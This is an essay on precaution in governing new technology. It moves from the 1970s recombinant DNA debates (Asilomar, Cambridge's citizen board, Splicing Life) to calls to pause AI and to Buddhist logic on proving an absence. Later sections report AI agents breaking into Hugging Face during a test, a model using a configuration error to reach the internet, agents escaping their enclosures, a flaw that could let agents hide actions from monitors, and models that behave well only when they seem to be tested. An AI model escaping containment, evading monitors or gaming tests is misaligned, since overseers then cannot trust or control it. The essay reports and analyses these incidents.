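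Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to object. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Pollack feared "a real disaster" if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause cancer in people, and some months later Berg agreed to postpone the experiment.

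Berg understood his splice much better than any developer understands a language model, because he had designed it. But he did not know whether the bacterium would survive outside the laboratory, settle in somebody's intestine or pass the new gene on. Other researchers ran "shotgun" experiments, in which they broke up an animal's entire DNA and put the fragments into bacteria without knowing what each fragment did. *Splicing Life*, the 1982 report on genetic engineering by the President's Commission, quotes the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who pointed out that people can stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, "but you cannot recall a new form of life".

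### Asilomar and the scale of precautions

In July 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. The following February, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who did this research or were considering it, and specialists in its hazards. Four lawyers also attended. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists recalls that their job was to warn the scientists how severely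 society would punish them if something escaped.

The organisers wrote in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that ignorance of the hazards had compelled them to recommend caution. They did not conclude that all work should wait until the ignorance was gone. They proposed to match the precautions to the estimated risk, starting strictly and adjusting as evidence came in:

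| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces sprays |
| Moderate | Fragments of mammal DNA, which might contain hidden viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
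| High | Combinations that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

They asked researchers not to do some experiments at all for now. These included splicing genes from the most dangerous pathogens, splicing genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

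This statement was clear enough for a graduate student to put into practice right away. Unlike Geshe Lobsang Monlam's rule for AI, it did not require proof of harmlessness, and a visitor could check most of the precautions by walking round the laboratory. The participants voted on the draft section by section, by a show of hands, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with such precautions in place.

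The participants at Asilomar reached agreement partly by limiting the subject. The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the published statement covers only containment, training and further research on the hazards. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that many of those present were worried about biological weapons, but the organisers ruled out discussing them on the grounds that a 1972 international convention already covered them. Nobody tried to settle whether people ought to alter human heredity, and the meeting's four days would probably not have been enough to do so.

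Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the Asilomar meeting's legacy is a model of scientific self-regulation, rather than any particular rule. Under this model, scientists expect to earn the public's trust by governing themselves. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Researchers who took federal money had to follow the guidelines, while private companies followed them voluntarily. The people who washed laboratory glassware or lived near the laboratories had almost no part in writing them.

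### Nine residents of Cambridge

When Harvard disclosed its plan to build a P3 laboratory, its scientists argued publicly about the danger. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster", and said he thought they were motivated by excitement. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council held two public hearings and then voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on what to do next.

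The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members, and he explained in a letter to the council which options he had rejected (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people wanted supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted biologists because the subject was so difficult, but the dispute had begun among biologists, and he doubted he could find any who had not already taken a side.

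He instead appointed nine residents from different parts of the city, none of whom did laboratory research. They included the commissioner of health, a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a nurse, a community activist, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. *One city's concern*, a press account from February 1977, also lists a professor of urban planning.

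Sullivan gave the board a narrow question, whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. Vellucci's worry about monsters was partly about whether people should make new forms of life at all, which the board had no instructions to consider. The board could only advise, but it could hire scientific consultants if Sullivan approved, ask for the laboratories' plans, and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. Sullivan also asked the two universities to let the commissioner of health attend their safety committees' meetings and to send him the minutes, so that the city would not have to rely entirely on their assurances.

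The board usually met twice a week and spent about a hundred hours on the question between late summer and January. The council extended the moratorium to give the board time. The members read the NIH guidelines, heard scientists on both sides, and staged a mock trial in which the two sides argued and questioned each other. A layperson who can't evaluate an experiment can still notice when an expert avoids a question, or when two opponents agree about the facts and differ only about how much risk is acceptable.

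This partly solved the problem that Hardwig had left open, of the patient whose doctors disagree. The board could look for precautions that made sense whichever scientists were right about the probability of an epidemic, so it didn't have to decide between them. For example, a scientist who expects to find nothing and one who is frightened both have reason to test whether the bacteria survive in laboratory workers' intestines. The first expects the result to reassure the public, and the second expects it to give early warning.

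In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The *Harvard Crimson* reported that the board had taken these conditions from other groups that had studied the research. The board wanted specially weakened bacteria for P3 work, the kind of monitoring just described, safety training for everyone doing the work, and a place for laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees. The *Crimson* also reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed. Wald, a Nobel laureate, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". His praise is better evidence of a fair process than Meselson's, because the board had recommended allowing research that Wald opposed.

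The council turned the recommendations into law in February. The law made the NIH guidelines compulsory for companies as well as universities, banned P4 work, and created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee of citizens to oversee the laboratories. That December, three members of the old board urged the new committee to begin with a broad review, according to *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977). By 1979, New York, Maryland and five towns had passed laws modeled on Cambridge's.

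The arrangement gave a say to only some of the people who bore the risk. A dangerous bacterium could have spread beyond the city, but residents of Boston and Somerville had no seats on the board. A researcher who disliked the rules could also move to a town that had none. Both are reasons for a national rule, though local boards may still be better at finding out who works in a laboratory and what frightens the neighbours.

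### What the tests found

The President's Commission reported that, by 1982, nobody had found a physical injury caused by an organism made with gene splicing. NIH had gradually relaxed its guidelines, and most molecular biologists thought their original worries had been exaggerated. The absence of injuries was weak evidence of safety, because researchers had been working under precautions designed to prevent them. Stronger evidence came from specialists in infectious disease who had studied K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. They concluded that it could not colonise a normal human gut and that a bit of foreign DNA would not make it cause disease.

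The Commission observed that, because neither danger nor safety had been finally proved, the decision to restrict an experiment had come to depend on which side had to prove its case. At first, researchers had to show that their work was safe. After a few years of evidence, opponents had to show that the work was dangerous, at least for most types of experiment. The Fiqh Academy's presumption about doubtful harms also assigns the burden of proof, but NIH shifted that burden as the facts changed. Some scientists still urged caution, and in early 1982 NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA decided against making the guidelines voluntary.

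Cambridge delayed good research for seven months because of a danger that, as far as anyone can tell, did not exist. Critics could fault the city for this, but the residents had to decide in 1976, when scientists disagreed about the danger. The conditions they recommended let the research proceed while it produced the missing evidence.

They were also fortunate that their hazard was easier to test. A biologist can feed K12 to volunteers and count how many bacteria survive. A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, but K12 does not. K12 also remained the same strain for years, whereas developers keep replacing their models. Anyone who cites Asilomar to argue for halting AI development therefore needs to explain which tests could end the halt.

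### Three religious leaders write to the president

In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living bacterium that breaks down oil. Four days later Claire Randall of the National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference published a joint letter about genetic engineering. They warned of "a new era of fundamental danger". They asked who would control the new organisms, who would benefit, and whether companies should decide such matters based on profit. They also wrote that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before", and feared that somebody would try to "correct" human beings by genetic means to fit his own idea of humanity.

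Their requests were all about procedure. They wanted President Carter to let representatives of a broad range of society consider the questions and advise the government, Congress to revise the patent laws, and governments to agree on international guidelines. A president could act on these requests, but a biologist who wanted to know whether it was acceptable to put a human gene into a mouse would have learned from them only that the question was serious.

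Carter's science adviser passed the matter to the President's Commission, an ethics panel that Congress had created to study medicine and research. It found that at least fifteen federal agencies had some part in genetic engineering but none was in charge of the whole field, so the three leaders had been right that nobody was looking after the larger questions. The Commission left out laboratory accidents, which other bodies were already studying, and focused on the use of gene splicing in humans. It published *Splicing Life* in November 1982, when Ronald Reagan was president.

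### "Playing God"

The Commission asked the three organisations to explain what was specifically theological about their concern. The organisations appointed a Jesuit, a Protestant theologian and Rabbi Seymour Siegel, who was also one of the eleven commissioners. Other religious scholars also commented. By the Commission's account, the theologians regarded gene splicing as a matter of responsibility, not as a forbidden power. They taught that people are in some sense co-creators with God and have a duty as well as a right to use nature for human benefit. Each worried about particular applications, but none argued that reason or revelation showed the technique itself to be against nature. The Commission therefore had no religious rule for telling good applications from bad.

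It then examined what people might mean by "playing God", and separated several ideas:

- Some people feel awe at the discovery of how life works. The Commission took this feeling seriously but did not consider it an objection.
- Others think that scientists are interfering with nature. But so does anyone who prescribes spectacles or repairs a heart. If the complaint is that gene splicing violates God's purposes, somebody has to give a reason for thinking so.
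- Others object to crossing the boundaries between species. Farmers have long done this by breeding mules and tangelos. Gene splicing could, however, produce mistakes that reproduce themselves, or partly human creatures whom people would treat as slaves.
- Finally, people may doubt that anyone is wise enough to use such power, because nobody can foresee all the consequences.

The Commission considered the last idea the rational core of the phrase. On this reading, "don't play God" means "remember how little you know", which is good advice for anyone who makes something that can multiply, but is not enough to decide which experiments to cancel. Though careful, the analysis treats most of the objection as a worry about consequences. It leaves out most of the view of a believer who thinks some acts are wrong even when they turn out well. The exception is human-animal hybrids, where the Commission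 admitted that it could not say where the wrong would lie and asked for further study.

Pope John Paul II had shown a month earlier that a religious leader could be more specific. Speaking to scientists in October 1982, he supported gene splicing to help people with chromosomal diseases and condemned experimental manipulation of human embryos. The Commission put the statement in a footnote. A researcher can tell what the condemnation forbids, and an ethics committee can check whether the researcher has complied. The condemnation depends on a moral claim about embryos, which many people reject, but not on any unknown fact about recombinant DNA.

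### Did officials narrow the debate?

In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans studied decades of writing on human genetic engineering and traced which authors had influenced the others. In the 1960s, theologians such as Paul Ramsey argued with scientists about ends, including whether humanity should try to improve itself at all. Later writers mostly took a few ends for granted, such as avoiding harm and respecting consent, and asked whether a given technique served them. Evans calls the earlier debate "thick" and the later one "thin".

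He attributes the change to the audience. As government advisory bodies took over the subject, people increasingly wrote for unelected officials. Such officials have to justify their decisions to citizens of every creed, so they prefer arguments based on a few ends that everybody seems to share. They found a professor of bioethics who could say whether patients had given informed consent much more useful than a theologian who asked what human life is for.

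*Splicing Life* gives Evans some support. The Commission said that secular observers had raised essentially the same concerns as the religious leaders, and that it therefore did not need to discuss them in religious terms. But officials did give some attention to ends. The Commission devoted whole sections to what parents would owe their children, whether equal opportunity requires correcting genetic bad luck, and who should control the technology. The House Committee on Science and Technology's hearing record, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), shows the chairman opening an afternoon session on how ethics should affect science policy. The Asilomar scientists had already limited their recommendations to safety in 1975, in a statement addressed mainly to other scientists.

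A defender of the Commission can also point out that it asked the theologians for their objections and they proposed no prohibition, so officials had none to adopt. Evans might answer that the Commission asked only for what a government could use, and that a summary limited to that would leave out much of what theologians say about human purposes.

The best argument for a thin debate is that a law binds Baptists, Jews and atheists alike, and each of them deserves reasons that do not depend on someone else's faith. This is persuasive when officials intend to forbid or compel something, but less so for a commission that could only educate and advise. The commissioners could have printed the theologians' full disagreement about human purposes alongside their own analysis without imposing religion on anyone.

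### A watchdog inside the funding agency

The Commission wanted a permanent body to consider the intended uses of gene splicing as well as the accidents. It suggested several designs, including a commission of eleven to fifteen members from outside the government, most of whom might be non-scientists. Federal agencies would have to publish the body's recommendations on regulation and then adopt them or explain why not. The Commission also wanted the body independent of NIH, because an agency that pays for research has an interest in finding it acceptable.

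The Commission's authority expired on 31 March 1983, the date of its final report, *Summing Up* (President's Commission, 1983). That June, dozens of religious leaders signed a resolution against engineering traits into the human germ line (the sperm, eggs and early embryos through which changes pass to later generations). The resolution stated a definite rule, which the 1980 letter had not done. NIH's committee took on the review of gene therapy and declined for the time being to consider proposals for germ-line changes. It added experts in ethics and law and discussed proposed treatments in public, before and after the first approved trial in 1990. But it remained part of NIH, so the government accepted the Commission's advice about broader membership and subject matter more readily than its advice about independence.

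NIH could control most of the field without a new law because universities depended on government grants and risked losing them if they ignored the guidelines. In 1982, by the Commission's figures, industry's support for academic research was only about 4 per cent of the government's. Today's leading AI laboratories depend mainly on private investment and sales, so a government that wanted the same control over them would have to pass a law.

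The biologists' position was already changing. The South Seattle Emerald article describes how the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities own patents on federally funded inventions, brought a rush of venture capital into biotechnology. According to the article, researchers became afraid to discuss their work openly, and Asilomar probably could not be repeated with so much money at stake. In March 1982 the heads of five universities and eleven companies met at Pajaro Dunes, up the coast from Asilomar, to discuss commercial ties. The meeting was private, whereas Asilomar had admitted 21 journalists.

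## Calls to stop building what is not understood

Some people want AI developers to stop, without naming a date for resuming, because they believe nobody should build something this powerful until somebody understands it. The biologists who stopped some gene splicing in 1974, by contrast, expected to resume once somebody had assessed the risks, and within seven months they had agreed how to do so. The call to stop AI development is a demanding form of precaution, the policy of restricting an activity that may do grave harm before anyone has proved the harm. A religious leader can adopt this position without learning how a model works, since it is enough to know that the makers can't fully explain it either.

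### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known demand of this kind. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In March 2023, an earlier letter from the Institute had asked for a pause of only six months. Mowshowitz begins his history of such appeals with that letter in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

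*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti among the first signatories. Moore wants developers to work quickly on tools that cure diseases, but considers it immoral, dangerous and unnecessary to create autonomous machines "that nobody knows how to control". Kim fears that a race without moral limits would waste AI's potential to relieve suffering. Neither Moore nor Kim cites scripture, and an atheist could give the same reasons.

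The demand is hard to apply because it does not specify who must do what. The Statement's preamble defines superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin's press release uses "most". A model that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not plan a kitchen might be illegal under the press release's definition and legal under the preamble's. Developers also can't reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. A law would need a measurable stand-in for ability, such as the amount of computing used in training, and would then stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

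The ban could be lifted once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public supports building it. Pollsters can establish whether scientists agree, even though nobody can yet establish whether a superintelligence would be safe. The signatories leave open how broad the consensus must be, whether it should include scientists whose employers want to build superintelligence, and how to measure public support. The Institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because some of the 95 per cent may want rules without opposing a race, or may have no opinion. The poll also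 didn't cover people in other countries, such as Nigeria and Indonesia, who would have to live with the result too.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures in a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. Much ordinary licensing works this way. A drug company, for example, may not sell a pill until it has tested it, but it knows which trials the regulator wants. The Statement doesn't name any test that would satisfy its signatories, whereas the residents of Cambridge could at least ask biologists to look for the bacteria in laboratory workers' intestines.

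### Why the graver forecast might deserve priority

Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, tried to explain why a prediction of ruin should prevail over a prediction of abundance when experts disagree. He made the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his rule of giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas's premises were that modern technology puts an enormous amount at stake and that people can foresee much less than they can cause. He added the axiom that nobody may make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". On this view, people may risk their own wages, but even very good odds do not justify risking the future of humanity.

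Jonas also thought that people could learn what they value through fear, because they recognise an evil sooner than a good. Since few people fear for their descendants as they fear for themselves, he made it a duty to imagine the disaster and let the thought affect them. He wanted people to base these imagined disasters on the best available science. In Mint's *AI has a god problem*, the South Carolina pastor Joseph Hutchinson instead begins from the Book of Revelation, telling his congregation that "AI wants to be God". His sermon may be just as frightening, but it gives people no way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

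Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, distinguishes Jonas's rule from the precautionary principle that legislators use. The legal principle is provisional, and officials adjust their restrictions as evidence comes in. Jonas believed that uncertainty about large technologies would never go away, so he proposed a permanent moral obligation triggered by the mere possibility of the worst case. Guillaume finds the legal principle weak because economic interests moderate it, and Jonas's rule politically weak because he never worked out how a democracy would apply it. Jonas even considered whether averting ecological ruin might require a benign tyranny or a useful lie. Dinneen reads those passages as warnings meant to frighten people into changing while they still have a choice. On either reading, the Statement's demand for public support is a clear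 improvement on Jonas's rule, and its ban is closer to the legal principle because it could be lifted.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can say that their warning prevented it. That claim is fair if they got a dam repaired before a flood. It is weaker for the fears about gene splicing, because the E. coli strain K12 would probably have done no harm even if it had escaped. A warning can be reasonable when people give it and still turn out to be wrong, and a rule of precaution needs some way to find out when that has happened.

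### Non-observation of negative causes

Geshe Lobsang Monlam builds AI himself, although his standard of care would forbid nearly everything if taken literally. Green and Bratu (2026) report in *Civic AI* that he taught himself computer science and leads Monlam IT, a group in the Tibetan exile community of Dharamsala, India, that makes software for translating Tibetan texts. He spoke at the Oxford conference on 25 March 2026. According to Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green, his full rule is that an AI system may act only after showing, "through non-observation of negative causes", that it will do no harm. The quoted phrase makes the rule more exact because it recalls a long argument among Indian philosophers about how anybody can know that something isn't there.

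The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti, who probably lived in the seventh century, accepted only three kinds of evidence for an inference. The first is a thing's nature, as when someone infers that a sissoo is a tree because sissoos are a kind of tree. The second is an effect, as when someone infers fire from smoke on a hill. The third is non-cognition, or not perceiving something, which can establish that it is absent. He needed the third kind partly because Buddhists deny that there is a lasting soul, and he wanted people to be able to infer its absence.

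According to Gorisse's *Jain Conceptions of Non-Cognition*, he held that failing to perceive a thing shows that it is absent only if the thing is normally perceptible and the conditions for perceiving it are met. A woman who looks round a small, well-lit room and sees no elephant can be sure that there is none. She couldn't be sure of this in the dark, and even in good light she can't rule out a ghost, because she might not see one that was there.

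The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti* adds that, for Dharmakīrti, perceiving an absence means perceiving something else that lacks the missing thing. A driver knows he is out of petrol, for example, because he can see that the tank contains only air. Researchers who look inside a language model can see only a small part of it, so failing to find something there does not show that it is absent.

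Dharmakirti's longest list has eleven forms of non-cognition. In the one closest to Monlam's phrase, a person infers the absence of an effect from the absence of its cause: there is no fire on the hill, so there is no smoke. This works because smoke always comes from fire. But harm can come from a hidden habit in the model, a careless operator, a thief who steals the password, or a combination of all three, so an inspector would need a complete list of causes before he could infer from their absence that there will be no harm.

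Another form on the list suits AI better. A person can infer that something is absent by seeing something incompatible with it, as when a fire burning in a room shows that the room isn't cold. An inspector who sees that a model's computer is disconnected from every network can conclude that the model can't email strangers, without searching billions of weights for a motive. Monlam's translation software allows a similar check. It only prints English sentences, and a monk who reads Tibetan can compare them with the original before anyone teaches from them.

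*A Re-Examination of Imperceptibility in the Case of anupalabdhi* (Miao, 2022) sets out a puzzle in Dharmakirti's condition. The commentator Dharmottara counted an object as perceptible when it is present along with everything else needed to see it, such as light. But then an absent object is never perceptible, and the rule never applies. In practice, one can bring an elephant into the room and see whether the woman notices it. AI testers can do much the same by planting faults in a model, as Hubinger and colleagues did with their insecure code, and counting how many the auditors find. The count measures how well the tests find planted faults, which may be easier to find than others.

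### What a clean test is worth

Dharmakirti's condition can be put in numbers. Suppose that one in five new systems would do serious harm, so the chance of harm before testing is h = 0.2. The tests catch a share d of the harmful systems and never raise a false alarm. The chance that a system is harmful even though its tests came back clean is then

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)].

Out of a thousand systems, 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless, and all 800 pass. The result depends on how many of the 200 pass with them:

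| Share of harmful systems caught | Harmful systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 45% | 110 | 910 | 12.1% |
| 10% | 180 | 980 | 18.4% |

In the first row, finding no problem lowers the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. In the last row the probability hardly changes, because the tests would probably have missed a problem if there were one. The developer can announce in both cases that tests found no problem.

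The middle row shows what happens when models recognise tests. Suppose that half of the 200 harmful systems behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. Tests that catch nine in ten of the others find 90 and miss 110, so the developer thinks the chance that a system that passes is harmful is 2.4 per cent when it is really 12. Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. A second test that caught 90 per cent of harmful systems independently of the first would leave only 2 of the original 200, but if it looks as artificial as the first, the systems that recognise tests will pass both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good conduct in Anthropic's blackmail test may have depended on signs that it was being tested, which is some reason to worry about this.

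The Jain philosopher Akalanka, who criticised Dharmakirti in the eighth century, thought that people could know the absence even of things they can't perceive. Nobody can see a mind, but when a man dies, those around him rightly infer from the loss of its usual signs that his mind is gone. It is less safe to infer in the same way from years of good conduct that a model has no harmful disposition, because its conduct, unlike a corpse's stillness, may depend on signs that it is being observed.

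The starting figure of one in five is invented. If it were one in a hundred, tests that catch 90 per cent of faults would leave a danger of about one in a thousand. Much of the public quarrel is about the starting figure, for which nobody has good evidence. The quality of the tests is easier to improve and check. Monlam's rule therefore becomes usable if a regulator sets a minimum for d and requires the developer to demonstrate it on faults planted by someone else.

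### The intrusion at Hugging Face and the pauses after it

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at computer attacks. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

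The break-in happened during a safety test. A developer has to run a system to learn whether it is safe, and until then relies on the barriers around it, so somebody has to know that those barriers are working.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and moved resources to safety. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their enclosures. They succeeded in several ways, reaching other systems and the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used.

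People can find a cause of harm without recognizing it as one, as happened with a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's source code had contained the fix since February, before anyone knew that the flaw was a security hole, but no new version had come out.

OpenAI said that its agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could use while hiding from its monitors. The agents had found other flaws, so the search was far from cursory. But METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, disclosed in October that a review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production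 safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's pause, unlike the Statement, set a definite piece of work to finish before resuming. But the company chose the work, did it and judged the result, so the public has to rely mostly on its word.

The incidents made calls to slow down more common inside the industry. Dario Amodei argued for pacing development in September, and employees of AI developers wrote a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two Catholic specialists told OSV News the industry leaders' calls were worth heeding. In May, Leo XIV had already asked for a slower pace. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed similar appeals from governments but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments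 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now without waiting for "another warning shot".

By November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was also alarmed. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he says superintelligence is arriving and asks the industry to stop assuming it is inevitable. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang did not go that far. He wants the industry to leave its "default path" but still believes it can build technology that gives everyone more control over their lives.

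### The price of waiting

If AI can cure diseases, people will die while developers wait. Moore responds that developers should keep building medical tools and stop only the race to superintelligence. That works as long as the two stay separate, but a general model that could design drugs without help would be both a medical tool and part of that race.

For ordinary systems, one can directly compare the expected harm from waiting with the expected harm from going ahead. Suppose a hospital's model for detecting sepsis would save 40 lives a year, but after some weak tests there is still an 18 per cent chance of a fault that would kill 100 patients before anyone noticed. Using the model at once carries an expected loss of 18 lives. Another three months of testing would catch nine in ten such faults and reduce the expected loss to about 2, but 10 patients whom the model could have saved would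 die during the delay. The hospital should wait, because testing would save about 16 lives and lose 10. If the fault would kill only 50 patients, testing would save about 8 lives and still lose 10, so the hospital should go ahead.

Jonas would refuse to make this calculation for humanity as a whole, since no number of cures could compensate for extinction. He has a point about extinction, but that is no reason to delay a sepsis model that can at worst harm one hospital's patients. Critics who say that nothing could meet the standard that precaution sets are usually objecting to the mistake of applying the extinction standard to everything. The Asilomar scientists avoided this mistake by matching their precautions to the estimated danger. The Fiqh Academy avoids it by permitting AI unless it fails a condition.

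Competition can make it riskier for one developer to stop alone. If a developer whose tests catch 90 per cent of harmful systems stops work, and its customers go to one whose tests catch 10 per cent, their chance of getting a harmful system rises from 2.4 per cent to 18 per cent. Every laboratory can use this argument to keep going, and each probably believes that it is the careful one. The argument is a better reason to restrict all laboratories than to exempt any of them, which is why Miotti addresses governments. Governments face the same difficulty among themselves, because a country that stops needs to know whether the others have. Outsiders can see a very large data centre, but they can't tell by looking at it what is being trained there.

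Religious bodies can refuse to buy or invest in certain AI, whatever rivals do. On 30 October Pope Leo wrote that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control, in a post quoted by NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026). A Catholic hospital choosing between two products could follow that advice by asking each supplier for its error rates. In November the American bishops adopted guidelines against investing in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, as Mint's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections* reports. Their fund managers will need a more definite test to decide which shares to sell.

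### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids everything, because nearly any action carries some risk of grave harm, and so does doing nothing. Under the principle, a hospital may not install a sepsis model, because it might kill somebody, but may not leave it out either, because patients might die of sepsis that it would have caught. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Somebody who has just read about Hugging Face, for example, will think of rogue agents and may overlook the cure that somebody with an ill sister would think of.

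Jonas's rule was meant to settle such cases by giving priority to the worst outcome, and Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe. But people can fear a catastrophe from building superintelligence or from not building it. An advocate can say that without it, humanity may fail to stop an engineered plague.

Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can later correct is more useful here than the ranking of fears. If a government delays superintelligence by five years and finds that it was too cautious, it can lift the ban, although it can't bring back those who died in the meantime. A government that allows superintelligence and loses control may be unable to correct its mistake. This favours delay, but only if the government spends the five years developing better tests and preparing for the plague by other means. A ban can also become hard to reverse if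 officials and companies come to depend on it, so whoever imposes one should say at the start what evidence would lead them to lift it.

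## Developers who consult traditions to shape a model's character

While some religious leaders were asking AI developers to stop, others were in San Francisco advising Anthropic. From March 2026 the company invited clergy and scholars to discuss what character its model, Claude, should have. Olah later told the Vatican that a laboratory could not answer that question. Advisers who come in at this stage can influence a model before it reaches the public, but they depend on the developer, which chooses whom to invite and what to do with the advice.

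### Where rules run out

Suppose a woman's father has dementia and keeps asking for his wife, who died years ago. The woman asks a chatbot whether she may tell him that his wife is at the shops. A model trained never to help anyone deceive will refuse her, while one trained always to comfort people may approve lies that she will regret. An exception for dementia would deal with her case, but not with that of a man whose father is merely forgetful and would want to be told the truth.

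Anthropic drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service for its first model constitution, published in 2023, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply the constitution's guidelines to situations they did not cover. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced them with an 84-page document that gives reasons for most of its guidance. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the new document is written for Claude itself. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors.

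Anthropic kept a few absolute prohibitions, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). A fixed rule suits that case because an exception is almost never justified, and the people who ask for one will have prepared clever arguments.

### From a document to a disposition

The developer uses the constitution during training to adjust the model's weights, so the trained model normally doesn't consult it before answering, as an unsure clerk would look up a regulation. Suppose the model's first draft to the woman is "I can't help you lie to your father." The trainers have the model criticise this draft in the light of a passage on honesty and care, then write a better one. The new draft might suggest that she respond to the feeling behind her father's question by saying, "You miss her. Tell me how you met." The trainers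 then use this second answer as a training example. They can also have a model rank two answers by how well each fits the constitution, then adjust the weights to make answers like the higher-ranked one more likely.

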